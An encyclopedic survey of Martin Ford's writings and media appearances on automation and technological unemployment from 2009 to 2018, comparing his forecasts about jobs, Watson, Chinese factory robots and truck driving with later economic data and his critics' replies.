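# Martin Ford's articles and media appearances on automation and AI

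## The first articles on automation and consumer demand, 2009 to 2012

Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur and author, has argued since 2009 in books, articles, interviews and talks that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could leave much of the workforce without paid work. This is usually called technological unemployment, a lasting loss of jobs because machines do the work and too few new jobs replace it. Ford reached his largest audience with his 2015 bestseller, *Rise of the Robots*, but he had published the core of the argument by the end of 2011.

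Ford has a computer engineering degree from the University of Michigan and a business degree from UCLA, according to the biography on his website. He is not an economist. In Business Today's *Interview with Martin Ford*, he recalled working as an engineer for four years, going to business school, and then taking a dull finance job at a technology company that laid him off after six months. He then started a small software firm, where he began to see what technology could do to jobs. This led him to self-publish *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), which sold five copies in its first month.

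The book challenges the idea of the Luddite fallacy, named after the English textile workers who rose against machinery in 1811. Economists use the term for the belief that labour-saving machines reduce total employment in the long run. They reason that a machine lets each worker produce more, so prices fall. Shoppers spend the money they save on other things, and the firms selling those things hire more workers. Some people lose their jobs, but the total number of jobs holds up. Ford accepted that this had been true in the past but thought it would stop being true.

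### The demand argument

The tunnel of the title is a thought experiment. About a billion points of light drift through it. Each light represents a consumer, and its brightness shows that person's spending power. The screens on the tunnel's walls represent businesses. When a consumer buys something, their light touches a screen and dims a little, then brightens again on payday. Ford then takes away the jobs of ordinary workers, a few at a time, and considers what happens.

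A firm that automates saves on wages and at first loses almost no sales, since most of its customers work elsewhere. Every other firm has the same reason to automate. Once nearly all of them have, each is short of the customers whom the others laid off. The firms cannot easily return the machines they bought, so they cut more jobs, and sales drop again. The whole argument rests on the observation that workers and consumers are basically the same people. In *The Jobs of the Future*, a blog post from December 2009, Ford (2009) hoped business owners would come to recognise this.

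In an illustration with invented numbers, not Ford's own, ten firms each pay $1 million a year in wages, and the workers spend 90% of their pay, divided equally among the ten firms. Each firm therefore sells them $900,000 of goods. If one firm halves its wage bill, it saves $500,000. Its former workers spend $450,000 less, but that loss is spread across all ten firms, so the firm that made the cuts loses only $45,000 of sales. If all ten firms halve their wage bills, each saves $500,000 but loses $450,000 of sales.

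Each firm is still $50,000 better off, so this first round does not produce a collapse. In Ford's argument, the collapse comes when people who fear losing their income start spending less before they lose it. If the workers who still have jobs spend 70% of their pay instead of 90%, each firm's sales fall by $550,000, and automation has left every firm worse off. Ford therefore thought a downturn could arrive long before machines had taken most of the jobs.

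The standard reply is that the saved wages do not disappear. Owners receive them as profit, and when they spend or invest it, the money becomes other people's income. If competition instead forces the firms to cut prices, everyone's income buys more. In the example, owners would make up the entire loss of sales by spending or investing 90% of what they saved on wages. Brookings' *Meeting the automation challenge to the middle class and the American project* states the mainstream position that automation moves workers to different jobs and leaves the total number unchanged. The same article predicts that many of the new jobs will pay poorly, which supports part of Ford's argument, though not the part he cared about most.

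Ford answered that when income is concentrated among a few people, less of it is spent. He asked readers to imagine having an hour to sell as many $50 phones as possible, either to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or to a thousand ordinary people. Even a very rich man would not buy forty phones. If the owners in the example spend only 40% of what they save on wages, each firm's sales fall by $250,000. As for investment, Ford wrote that no rational owner expands production without expecting someone to buy the output.

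Ford agreed that falling prices leave people with money to spend, but argued that this spending creates jobs only if the industries that receive it need workers. Shops, restaurants and hotels had always needed them. He compared McDonald's, which had 400,000 employees and $59,000 of revenue per employee, with Google, which had 20,000 employees and about $1.08 million per employee, and asked what would happen when McDonald's began to look like Google. He argued that there was a "tipping point" past which firms would meet new demand by buying more machines.

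The claim about spending is the stronger half of Ford's argument, since rich households save more of an extra dollar than poor ones. But savings can finance investment, and governments and central banks can support demand when it falls. Ford asserted that investment would not fill the gap, but he did not measure it. He also could not say where the tipping point was. He listed stagnant wages, rising productivity and gradually rising unemployment as signs that it was approaching, but admitted in a footnote that unemployment had not risen in the years before the 2008 crisis. In *Long Term Unemployment*, the blog version, he wrote that total output could keep growing "for some time" while the gains went to a few people. That makes the argument hard to test, because years of decent growth would not count against it. Ford did say that if he was wrong, he expected it to be about the timing.

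### Paying people to finish school

In 2009, Ford proposed a tax and a payment to give consumers the spending power that wages would no longer provide. The tax would recapture wages that automation had removed. He gave the example of a product that costs $100 to make and sell, including $40 in wages. Automation cuts the wages to $10 and other costs by $10, so the product now costs $60. A new tax of $30 brings it to $90. The customer still gains a little from the better technology, and the state collects the $30 previously paid in wages.

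The payment resembles basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work, but Ford wanted the amount to vary from person to person. Education would matter most in setting a person's income, with further money for community work and for choices that limit harm to the environment. A "National Incentives Board", modelled on the central bank, would set the rates. Ford also suggested paying people to read books, with software to test whether they had read them.

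Ford wanted the tiers because the hope of a better job motivates people to finish school, and he feared that an equal income for doing nothing would take that hope away. He also thought that educated people commit less crime, vote with more knowledge and cope better with free time, and that the economy would still need a minority able to advance technology. Since nobody can tell in advance who will be in that minority, he thought everyone should have the incentive.

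Years later, Ford described a gentler version of the plan in the interview with Business Today. Everyone would get a minimum "no matter what", and those who completed their education would get "a little more". He said that basic income purists disliked the conditions, and that he hoped the conditions would make the idea easier for conservatives to accept. The tiers fit awkwardly with the demand argument, which requires only that many people have money and will spend it. Paying the least to those with the least schooling gives less to the people most likely to spend every dollar.

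### The columns of 2010 and 2011

The press was slow to notice the book. CNET News (2009) called it thoughtful and summed up the effects of technology described in it as "really bloody terrible". Ford's chance at a bigger readership came on 10 June 2010, when the website of Fortune and CNN Money published his article *What if there's no fix for high unemployment?* (Ford, 2010). The United States was coming out of a severe recession, and Ford asked what would happen if unemployment didn't fall. Most forecasters expected it to fall eventually because it always had.

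The column bases its arithmetic on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years, which makes it 32 times greater after a decade. Ford compared this to a monthly mortgage payment rising from $2,000 to $64,000. The comparison is vivid, but the column doesn't explain how many jobs 32 times the computing power can do. The passage on video rental is better. Blockbuster employed a large workforce in thousands of shops, while Netflix posted DVDs from a few automated warehouses, and streaming would soon eliminate the warehouse jobs too. Ford wrote that farm workers had once moved to factories and factory workers to services, but that this time automation would hit almost every sector at once.

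Ford also wrote *Your Job in 2020* for Forbes in 2010, according to his own list, *Writing*. The title makes 2020 a fair year to check his forecasts from that time. He was right about the video business, as Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in September 2010 and Netflix became a streaming company. But he was wrong about the labour market, where American unemployment fell from above 9% when the Fortune column appeared to 3.5% in February 2020. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job rose from about 75% to about 80% over the same years, so people giving up the search for work do not explain the fall. The pandemic pushed unemployment to almost 15% in April 2020, but most of that rise reversed within two years. Whole lines of work disappeared during the decade, much as Ford predicted, but people found other jobs.

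In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ford (2011) used Watson to make his argument about automation in *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?*, a Fortune column of 15 February. He wrote that Watson was not a "true thinking machine" and that human-like general intelligence was at least decades away and perhaps impossible. But he argued that specialised machines could still threaten nearly all jobs, because those jobs are specialised too. He added that once one copy of a program has learned a task, every other copy can have the skill almost at once. He later refined this argument into a test of how predictable a person's work is. The column also mentioned a trainable factory robot that the roboticist Rodney Brooks was reportedly building for as little as $5,000. The robot went on sale in 2012 for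 $22,000, and the company closed in 2018.

Five days later, in NPR's *The Dark Side of Watson* (2011), Ford used radiologists as his example because they spend their days looking at images, a task machines were getting better at.

The Atlantic ran three pieces by Ford that same week. Ford (2011), in *More on The Future Implications of IBM Watson Technology*, described them on 15 February as excerpts from the 2009 book, so they were not written in response to Watson. The third, *Artificial Intelligence is the Next Killer App* (Ford, 2011), starts from a business problem for Intel and Microsoft. Ordinary users no longer needed faster computers, so the industry had to find software that did. Ford guessed that this would be AI built into the office programs people already used. It would help workers at first and eventually let managers do without them. He added that the amount of education a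 job requires is little or no guide to whether a machine can do it. Microsoft put an AI assistant into Word and Excel in 2023, in line with the first part of his guess, though Nvidia made most of the money from the chips, not Intel.

By November 2011 Ford was writing for newspapers around the world. One column appeared in Papua New Guinea as *To the jobless economy* (2011) and in the United States as *Automating Toward A Jobless Economy* (2011). In it, Ford applied the demand argument to the policy debate of the day, arguing that tax cuts and stimulus spending will not get people to spend if they fear for their long-term income. He reported economists' objection that the existence of a tipping point was speculative, and replied that stagnant wages and spending on credit gave "ample reason to speculate". That modest claim was fair in 2011, but the same evidence also fits a debt crisis followed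 by a slow recovery.

### Watson goes to the doctor's

Ford's most specific early forecast was about medicine. The Washington Post had asked him for an article on Watson's prospects in the field, and he announced it on his blog on 16 September 2011. The blog oc1dean (2011) reproduced the text the next day in *Dr. Watson*. Ford expected Watson to read millions of case histories and become "a true diagnostic partner for physicians", offering a second opinion that doctors could rely on. He expected costs to fall because doctors would make fewer mistakes. Doctors might also need less malpractice insurance if courts shielded diagnostic software as the Supreme Court had shielded some makers of approved medical devices in 2008.

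Ford went further, suggesting that with a proven machine available, a physician might not need to see every patient. A new, lower-paid type of practitioner without a medical degree could examine people with diabetes or obesity and enter their symptoms into the computer. This would help with a predicted shortage of up to 150,000 doctors. Most doctors' jobs seemed safe to him for the time being, and he was more worried about underwriters, financial analysts and lawyers.

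IBM expected to have a first commercial version of Watson in 18 to 24 months, according to The Week's *Watson*. A year after the quiz show, David Ferrucci, a senior IBM scientist, could point in *Happy anniversary Watson* to a pilot at the insurer WellPoint and a cancer project at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. But in June 2012, MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* found the system still far from doing the job in a clinic. Later, Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* relayed a report that Watson had agreed with human experts in 99% of 1,000 cancer cases at the University of North Carolina. Such agreement shows that a machine can repeat what specialists already recommend, but not that patients do better.

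The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a system that used IBM's Watson to advise cancer doctors, but shelved it in 2016 without bringing it into routine use. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. By then, no new profession of Watson operators had appeared.

Ford had warned on his blog that in medicine the technology might advance faster than social acceptance, and that the American Medical Association might lobby to slow it down. Several readers told him he was being too cautious. Instead, large hospitals were willing to try Watson, but the product wasn't good enough. The failure of one company's system doesn't show whether a better machine could do what Ford described.

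## The 2013 article in Communications of the ACM

In July 2013, Ford's three-page opinion piece *Could Artificial Intelligence Create an Unemployment Crisis?* appeared in Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The editor-in-chief, Moshe Vardi, wrote an introduction to it.

Ford started from the claim that most of the work an economy needs is on some level routine and predictable. In a blog post about the article, *Could Robots and Automation cause an Unemployment Crisis* (2013), he stressed that this includes office work and many skilled occupations as well as factory work. Learning a new skill may not protect a worker, because machines are getting better at acquiring skills too. According to Stenger, a student who summarised the article for a Brock University wiki, Ford feared that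 people who lost one repetitive job would look for another and find too few left. His argument about demand then applies, since people without wages cannot buy much.

### Learning a job from its record

Ford used "routine" to describe more than assembly-line work. He explained the term best two years later, to an interviewer from a Beijing business school. *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?* (Tian and Mahajan, 2015) reports his test, which is that a machine might someday learn your job if another smart person could learn it by studying a record of everything you have done in it.

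Economists usually define routine work more narrowly. *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), describes it as tasks that follow well-defined procedures, whose steps a programmer could write down. Ford's test requires only examples, so a job can be predictable in his sense even if nobody can state its rules. People recognise faces without being able to explain how. The MIT economist David Autor calls this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. Machine learning offers a way around it because the program works out the pattern from past cases.

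Legal document review passes the test easily. In a large lawsuit, lawyers read a company's files and mark each one as relevant or not. *Future of Employment*, a set of slides from Long Finance, quotes a chemical company lawyer who used to fill auditoriums with colleagues for weeks to do this work. The marked files are the record, and a bright newcomer could probably learn from ten thousand of them how to mark the next one, as could a program.

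The work of a mediator who helps divorcing couples decide who keeps the house would be harder to automate. The files contain the final agreements but very little about what got two angry people talking, and the next couple will be angry about something else. A newcomer could read every file and still not know how to run a session. Ford told Tian and Mahajan that creative work and work involving a lot of personal contact were probably the safest for now, though he thought no job was completely safe in the long run.

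The test gives an odd result for physical work. Almost anyone could learn to clean a house from a record of how someone else did it, so housekeeping ought to be highly predictable. Yet Ford (2011), in *Krugman and DeLong on Automation*, had suggested that a radiologist's job might be easier to automate than a housekeeper's. Ford (2015), in *Rise of the Robots*, explained that software alone can do a knowledge job, while a lower-skilled job often involves handling objects. The test covers whether a machine could learn what to do, but not whether it has the dexterity to do it or costs less than a person, and "someday" gives no date.

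### What the computer scientists made of it

Ford had complained that technologists speculate freely about machines as capable as people, while most economists find permanent mass unemployment almost unthinkable. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with him on this point in *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously* on Overcoming Bias, though he thought Ford's first book was bad. The ACM article presented the technical half of Ford's argument to readers who could check it.

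In a letter to Communications of the ACM, Moti Ben-Ari challenged Ford's assumption that information technology would keep accelerating. He pointed out that nothing accelerates forever, and that transport and space flight had not done so for decades. Ford conceded that computing would slow down eventually but didn't expect it soon. Even if chips stopped improving at the old rate, he replied, progress could come from better software, parallel computing and new designs. Much of the progress in AI over the next decade did come from running neural networks on large numbers of graphics chips in parallel.

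Another reader, Paul Abrahams, thought Ford had not gone far enough in describing a world where work was becoming "less available and less essential". Abrahams, who had published an essay on the same subject in 1997, told Communications of the ACM that work would eventually be unnecessary for physical survival, and that the government should support anyone who asked. But he rejected Ford's suggestion that machines able to conceive new ideas might leave even the most capable people without jobs. He argued that audiences admire a ballet dancer for overcoming the limits of a human body, so a robot dancer would be far less interesting, however graceful it was.

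Ford also challenged economists to design a system that was neither a pure market nor a welfare economy. A later opinion piece in Communications of the ACM took up this challenge with the example of a robot that replaces a household's cleaner. Once the robot has paid for itself, the household saves money every week, but the cleaner has lost an income. The piece leaves open who should share in the saving. It also argues that computer scientists have a duty to think about such questions. That was perhaps the most Ford could expect from this audience, since computer scientists could judge whether a program might learn a paralegal's work but had no special knowledge of what the paralegal would do next.

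### Retraining and the average worker

Ford (2013), in *Technology is Killing Jobs for Skilled, College Educated Workers*, quoted his 2009 warning that college graduates tend to become knowledge workers, and that routine and entry-level knowledge jobs were at very high risk. He thought this might eventually weaken the incentive to go to college, even though more education is the usual advice to people whose jobs are at risk. Ford called this a very unconventional view for its time, but by March 2011 the economist Paul Krugman was making a similar point in the press. Macroresilience's *Advances in Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) traces Krugman's version to research by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane on how computers reduce the demand for routine tasks, including many that require a good deal of formal education.

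Ford gave his fullest account of the problem in *Ability to do creative, non-routine work will be a must*, published on the robotics website Robohub in April 2013. He argued that in the past, most displaced workers moved from routine work in one field to similarly routine work in another, perhaps learning a few new skills. If machines take over routine work everywhere, those workers will need jobs that are truly non-routine or creative. He doubted that many could manage it, because "50% of workers are average or below average".

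That last step is weak. Half of any group is below its median, however capable the group is. This was true of American farmhands in 1900, and their grandchildren became typists, nurses and engineers. Ford needed to show that ordinary people couldn't learn the remaining work, and a ranking of workers can't show that. Techdirt's *Rice University Professor* (2013), a reply to Vardi's own warnings about machines and jobs, points out that all jobs of the mind were niche careers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Someone in 1800 could have said that most people were not equipped for office work, and would have been right, but only about people at the time.

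Still, it was the grandchildren who became engineers, after decades of new schools, and a fifty-year-old truck driver does not have that long. Fernando Botelho, a social entrepreneur whom the Pew Research Center surveyed on the future of jobs, thought disruption was inevitable because education was improving more slowly than technology. If retraining works but takes too long, workers can face years of hardship, though that alone would not produce the permanent unemployment Ford had in mind.

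### Does new work always appear?

A job may survive even if a machine can learn most of its tasks, and the total number of jobs may not fall. In document review, for example, software took over much of the reading, yet the number of American paralegals and legal assistants grew from roughly 270,000 in 2013 to more than 320,000 in 2019.

Bank tellers are the favourite example of Ford's opponents. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* (2013) reports that the United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 cash machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. The machines replaced one of the tellers' tasks, and banks opened more branches and offered more services. But teller employment fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2022, as customers banked online instead of visiting a branch.

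Autor explains the first half of that story by saying that automation complements labour as well as replacing it. When a machine does part of a job, the worker's remaining tasks can become more valuable, and higher output can raise the demand for workers. He thinks journalists and experts tend to overlook this. When Tian and Mahajan asked Ford about people working alongside machines, he said that such jobs would exist but not in the millions, and that the machines would need less and less help.

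The broader case against Ford rests on history. Brookings' 2013 *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* recalls that John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930, and that a group of public intellectuals warned the president of a "cybernation revolution" in 1964. Between 1964 and 2007, the fastest computer became a billion times faster, yet the earnings of the median working-age man rose by about a third, and unemployment in 2007 was no higher than 5%, even counting people who had given up looking for work.

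Scott Winship makes the usual point in Brookings' *A Cheerful Welcome to the Robots, Our Future Work Overlords* that cheaper goods lead to new spending and new jobs. He adds that if the economy does need less labour, everyone could work fewer hours, as people have done for a century by retiring earlier. He accepts that people will choose this only if they can afford it, but expects prices to fall far enough that they can. However, automation rarely cuts everyone's hours by a quarter; it can just as well leave one person with no work, and lower prices are little help to someone without a wage.

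Ford told the Associated Press in 2013 that "the historical argument is compelling." In a remark to Slate, which Big Think repeated, he also accepted that new industries would appear, but he objected to what economists assumed about them. He expected a break with the past because he thought older machines replaced muscle, while the new ones could learn, and so could also learn the jobs that new industries create. The record since 1800 can neither refute nor support that argument, because it contains no such machines.

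Economists can also reply with comparative advantage, an argument that does not depend on history. Suppose a robot can process 20 invoices or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can process 2 invoices or cook 5 meals. The robot is better at both. But in the time it takes to cook one meal, the robot could process 20/10 = 2 invoices, while a person could process only 2/5 of an invoice. As long as robots are in short supply, it makes sense for them to process the invoices and for people to cook. This is one of the three limits to automation in *What Will Remain for People to Do*. The others are that people will prefer a human for some things, as Abrahams said of ballet, and that they will want a human to make certain moral judgments.

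The example also shows why this may be little comfort. The person's five meals save half an hour of robot time. If robots become so plentiful that an hour of one costs $4, no employer will pay more than $2 for an hour of the person's cooking. The work exists, but nobody can live on it, and a person who turns it down has no job. Autor writes that no fundamental economic law guarantees every adult a living "solely on the basis of sound mind and good character". So the economists have a strong argument that some work will remain, but a much weaker one that it will pay enough to live on. Ford's argument depends on ordinary people's wages falling below what they could live on, which could happen even if work remained. For that, the machines would have to be both very capable and very cheap.

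Machines were not replacing workers on a large scale in 2013. When the economist Brad DeLong wrote in 2011 that he saw no reason to expect more technological unemployment than in the past, Ford answered that the country needed over a million new jobs a year to keep up with population growth, and that within a decade or so technology was likely to hit millions of both low-skill and high-skill jobs. American employers added roughly 20 million jobs between 2011 and early 2020. Large-scale automation should also have made output per hour rise fast, but CEPR's *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* puts its growth at just under 3% a year from 1995 to 2005 and below 1.3% a year after 2006.

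### From the Associated Press to CNN

Ford's article came out in a year when automation was getting a lot of attention. That January, the Associated Press had run a series on technology and vanishing middle-class jobs that included a profile of Ford, *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013). In it, he described how his software firm used to ship disks, which other people made, packed and delivered, until customers could download the programs. The profile also describes a scenario from his first book in which machines leave 75% of American workers unemployed by 2089.

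The date makes the scenario almost impossible to check. A steady climb from the 9% unemployment of 2009 would add less than one percentage point a year. If the rate instead grew exponentially, as Ford said computing did, it would double about every 27 years and still be below 19% in 2036. The fall in unemployment up to 2020 counts against a steady climb, but someone who expects the rise to accelerate late could hold that view for a long time.

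The reaction was often hostile. At a robotics trade fair that month, the New York Times reporter John Markoff asked people in the industry whether robots meant higher unemployment. Payne (2013), in *John Markoff distills views regarding robots causing unemployment*, reports that Markoff summed up their answers as "Fiddlesticks!" Parramore (2013), in *Obsolete Humans?*, argued more convincingly that a financial crisis, not an influx of robots, caused unemployment to roughly double between 2007, when it was 4.6%, and 2009. Skidelsky (2013), in *The rise of the robots*, was more sympathetic, arguing that the fear of machines must be right in the very long run.

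In September, Frey and Osborne published the debate's most famous estimate, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they first marked 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then took ratings from a government database for nine features of each occupation, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires, and trained a program to predict the marks from the ratings. This was in effect a small version of Ford's test, because the program learned the experts' job from a record of 70 decisions. The program then produced a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers.

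Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs computers might be technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict how many of those jobs firms would automate, which depends on wages, costs and regulation. They also left out any new jobs, so their figure is compatible with full employment. Many readers took it for a forecast anyway. *When Robots Run the Show*, Truthdig's review of Ford's second book, says that machines will perform up to 47% of American jobs within two decades.

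The estimate also depends on how accurate those 70 judgments are. *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Future Work* (2017), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, ridicules the estimate's high scores for fashion models, barbers and carpet installers. ITIF went through the same 702 occupations by hand and put at most about 10% of jobs at risk. That figure also rests on judgment, so the gap between 10% and 47% mostly shows how much such estimates depend on who makes them.

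Experts still disagreed in August 2014, when Pew published a survey of 1,896 of them on whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. They split about evenly, according to Pelican Crossing's *Robots without software* (2014). Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT Technology Review, said in his survey response, which Elon University published, that no economic law requires new jobs to replace the old ones.

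That November, CNN ran Ford's column *Guess Who's Coming for Your Job*. In 2010 he had needed to persuade Fortune's readers that lasting unemployment was worth worrying about. By the CNN column, the worry had been in the news for nearly two years, and many people besides Ford had put it there.

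## Columns, broadcasts and talks at the height of the debate, 2015 to 2018

Ford published his first book himself, but an established publisher, Basic Books, brought out his second, *Rise of the Robots*, in May 2015. That November it won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award, worth £30,000. The seven judges included Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn. The World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* repeats the Financial Times' report that some judges disagreed with Ford's solutions but none questioned the force of his argument. Bigger newspapers now ran his articles, some of which contained forecasts specific enough to check.

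### Robots in Chinese factories

In *China's Troubling Robot Revolution*, published in The New York Times on 11 June 2015, Ford wrote that Chinese factory jobs might disappear even faster than American ones had. He reported that China accounted for about a quarter of the world's industrial robots in 2014, up 54% on the year before, but those figures are for robots sold that year. China had about an eighth of the robots already in use. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, expected China to have more factory robots than any other country by 2017. Midea, an appliance maker, planned to replace 6,000 workers in its home air-conditioning division, about a fifth of the division's staff, by the end of 2015. Foxconn, which assembles electronics for Apple, planned to automate about 70% of its factory work within three years.

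Ford thought China was unusually exposed to automation because its economy depended heavily on investment. Investment in things like factories and housing made up nearly half of national output, and consumer spending only about a third, roughly half the American share. Investment pays off only if somebody eventually buys the goods and rents the flats, so Chinese households would have to spend far more. But their income was small relative to the size of the economy, and by some estimates they saved as much as 40% of that income, partly because they couldn't count on the state in illness or old age. Robots would take away wages and give people another reason to save.

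The United States, Japan and South Korea had built a middle class on factory wages before they moved into services, while China would have to make that move with robots already in its factories. University didn't look like a reliable route to work, since only about half of China's 2013 graduates had found jobs by the middle of that year. Ford proposed stronger pensions, health care and unemployment insurance so that people would save less, and expected the government to eventually supplement incomes directly.

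The forecast about robots came true early. China overtook Japan in industrial robots in 2016, and by 2024 it had more than two million and was installing more each year than the rest of the world combined. Midea bought Kuka, a German robot maker. Foxconn's plan was less successful. Two weeks after the column, its chairman, Terry Gou, said that the press had got the figure wrong and that robots would do about 30% of the work in five years. In late 2022, Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou still employed around 200,000 people.

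Chinese factory work has shrunk slowly. Employment in industry and construction fell 7%, from about 230 million in 2014 to about 215 million in 2023, while the number of robots rose roughly ninefold. Ford had expected job losses to speed up, citing the 16 million factory jobs, about 15% of the total, that China lost between 1995 and 2002. That period was a poor precedent because Beijing was closing and downsizing state-owned factories, and tens of millions of workers lost their jobs for reasons that had little to do with machines.

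Ford's argument about spending was better supported. Household consumption was still only about 40% of Chinese output in 2024, and urban youth unemployment rose above 21% in June 2023. However, a property slump that began in 2021 probably explains more of the recent weakness than robots do.

### Graduates and truck drivers

In March 2016 Ford replied to Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who had argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the United States had entered an age of stagnation. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Ford (2016) expected to agree with Gordon about many things. The title of his Harvard Business Review article, *Economic Growth Isn’t Over, but It Doesn’t Create Jobs Like It Used To*, states where they differed. Over the next four years the American economy grew by a little over 2% a year and employers added more than 8 million jobs, so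 growth was still creating them.

The Financial Times article followed at the beginning of May 2016, two months after a program from Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Ford (2016) found the victory remarkable mainly because the system had largely trained itself. In the extracts that the economist Brad DeLong posted as *Must-read* (2016), Ford predicted that a nearly limitless number of specialised programs would take over predictable work, with no need for a general-purpose robot. He thought white-collar jobs mattered more than jobs in fast food or retail. As graduates' jobs "begin to evaporate", he predicted, people would lose faith in education as the answer to automation.

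Ford gave no date more specific than "the coming decades". In 2019 about 2% of American college graduates were unemployed, compared with nearly 4% of people who had only finished high school, so education still gave some protection against unemployment.

The Guardian article, from February 2017, is easier to check because it concerns a single occupation. Its headline, as given in Ford's own list, warned of an "economic tsunami" that might swallow one of the most common American jobs, truck driving. According to the Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017), the country had 1.8 million heavy-truck drivers. Automotive IQ's *Will self-driving trucks herald in a new social order?* describes a White House report from two months earlier that also saw a threat, estimating that 1.3 to 1.7 million of these jobs were at risk, but gave no year.

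Sandeep Kar, an industry analyst at Frost & Sullivan, was much more cautious. In FleetOwner's *Robots out to get truckers' jobs?*, he forecast that American highways would have no trucks running with an empty cab by 2025, and only 300 by 2035. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with self-driving trucks in 2025, slightly ahead of that schedule, and aimed to have a few hundred of them by the end of 2026. The United States had just over two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, more than when Ford wrote. A few hundred trucks are far too few to change that total noticeably, so Kar's forecast has been closer than Ford's or the White House's so far.

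### What Ford told broadcasters and the White House

Ford's interview on NPR's *Fresh Air* in May 2015 reached an audience beyond readers of business books. He spent much of it describing machines, according to the transcript published by the radio station WFDD. One company was building a robot that might eventually move a box every second, compared with every six seconds for an efficient worker. Another had a machine that made 350 to 400 hamburgers an hour. The hamburger company opened a restaurant in San Francisco in 2018, but the restaurant later closed.

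Ford described offshoring as what companies do before the technology is good enough to automate a job. He therefore expected automation to threaten Indian call centres. But he thought a young Indian lawyer with good software might compete with an experienced American one, because the software would supply the judgment that usually takes years to acquire. He said factories returning from China would create few jobs, and gave the example of a textile plant that might once have employed 2,000 people and now needed about 150.

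On 5 July 2016 President Obama's chief of staff, Denis McDonough, hosted a live online conversation with Ford and Robin Chase, co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar. MeriTalk reported that McDonough said jobs paying less than $20 an hour had an 80% probability of automation. That figure came from the Frey and Osborne estimates and led directly to the administration's policy. If machines will take low-paid work, the government should train people for better-paid work, and The White House (2016) presented its technology training programme in those terms.

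Ford, by contrast, had again called a graduate's job much easier to automate than a cleaner's in *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (Worrall, 2015), an interview from the year before. If so, training people for office work would move them into jobs that are easier to automate. At the White House he suggested one strategy for society as it stood and a guaranteed income for later. Bedard (2016), in *White House warned of ‘labor collapse’ from robots*, quotes him calling a basic income "probably inevitable". McDonough wanted to see the results of Finland's experiment first.

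Ford began his 14-minute TED talk of 25 April 2017, *How we'll earn money in a future without jobs*, with the Luddites and the Triple Revolution report, which had warned President Johnson about automation in 1964. According to EEDesignIt, Ford thought these false alarms had made people assume that new industries would always appear. His counterexample was the horse, which engines permanently replaced as a worker. The economist Wassily Leontief had made the same comparison in the early 1980s.

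The comparison between workers and horses is memorable but limited. Horses supplied only muscle power and could not retrain when engines supplied it more cheaply. People can learn other work, such as bookkeeping, though Ford would reply that machines are now taking over that work too. People can also own shares in the machines and vote for a government that taxes them. This gives some support to Ford's case for a basic income, but it makes permanent destitution less likely than the comparison suggests.

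Ford explained his doubts more fully in early 2018 on Jacob Morgan's podcast about the future of work. Morgan asked whether anything had changed since the book. Ford said that the technology had exceeded his expectations, but that the economic picture was "more murky" because unemployment was low. He suspected that inequality explained the odd combination of low unemployment, low inflation and "interest rates at zero". Rates were no longer at zero, however, as the Federal Reserve had raised them five times since late 2015.

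Morgan pressed Ford with two cases. The consulting firm Accenture had automated 10,000 jobs and retrained the workers, and McDonald's said that some restaurants with ordering kiosks had hired more staff. Ford answered that not every number-cruncher can become a strategic adviser, and that if McDonald's kept its staff, a rival could automate and charge less. Competition does limit how generous a single firm can be, but customers may pay more for service, as Ford partly conceded when he imagined McDonald's becoming "upscale fast food".

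They also discussed a German study that had found almost no effect of robots on the number of jobs. Ford hadn't read it, but he suggested that because Germany exports a great deal, its factories can use more robots, keep their workers and sell the extra output abroad. A restaurant or a shop can't do that. But in 2017 the economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues had found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two factory jobs, and that new service jobs made up the loss. Ford expected no such offset in services. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in the United States by several hundred thousand jobs over about two decades. That supports Ford on the direction of the effect, but the loss is small in a workforce of around 150 million.

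Ford expected Amazon's warehouses to need far fewer people before long, but the company grew from about 570,000 employees at the end of 2017 to 1.6 million four years later. He was more careful about self-driving cars, putting general availability 10 to 15 years away. Waymo has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities.

Ford called his broader time frame of 10 to 20 years "just a wild guess". A few months earlier, in *A Wary Futurist's Take On Robots And The Future of Work* (2017), he had written that the full impact might take 15 to 20 years to become obvious, or until as late as 2037. He also told Morgan that a basic income would make sense even without mass unemployment, if technology only turned good jobs into bad ones, which is much easier to defend than the claim of a jobless future.

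### Robin Hanson's objections

Ford listed reviews of *Rise of the Robots* on his blog and marked one as unfavourable. It was by the economist Robin Hanson, who had also disliked Ford's first book. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Hanson (2015) accepted that robots would probably take nearly all jobs eventually, but disputed that a large burst of automation was near.

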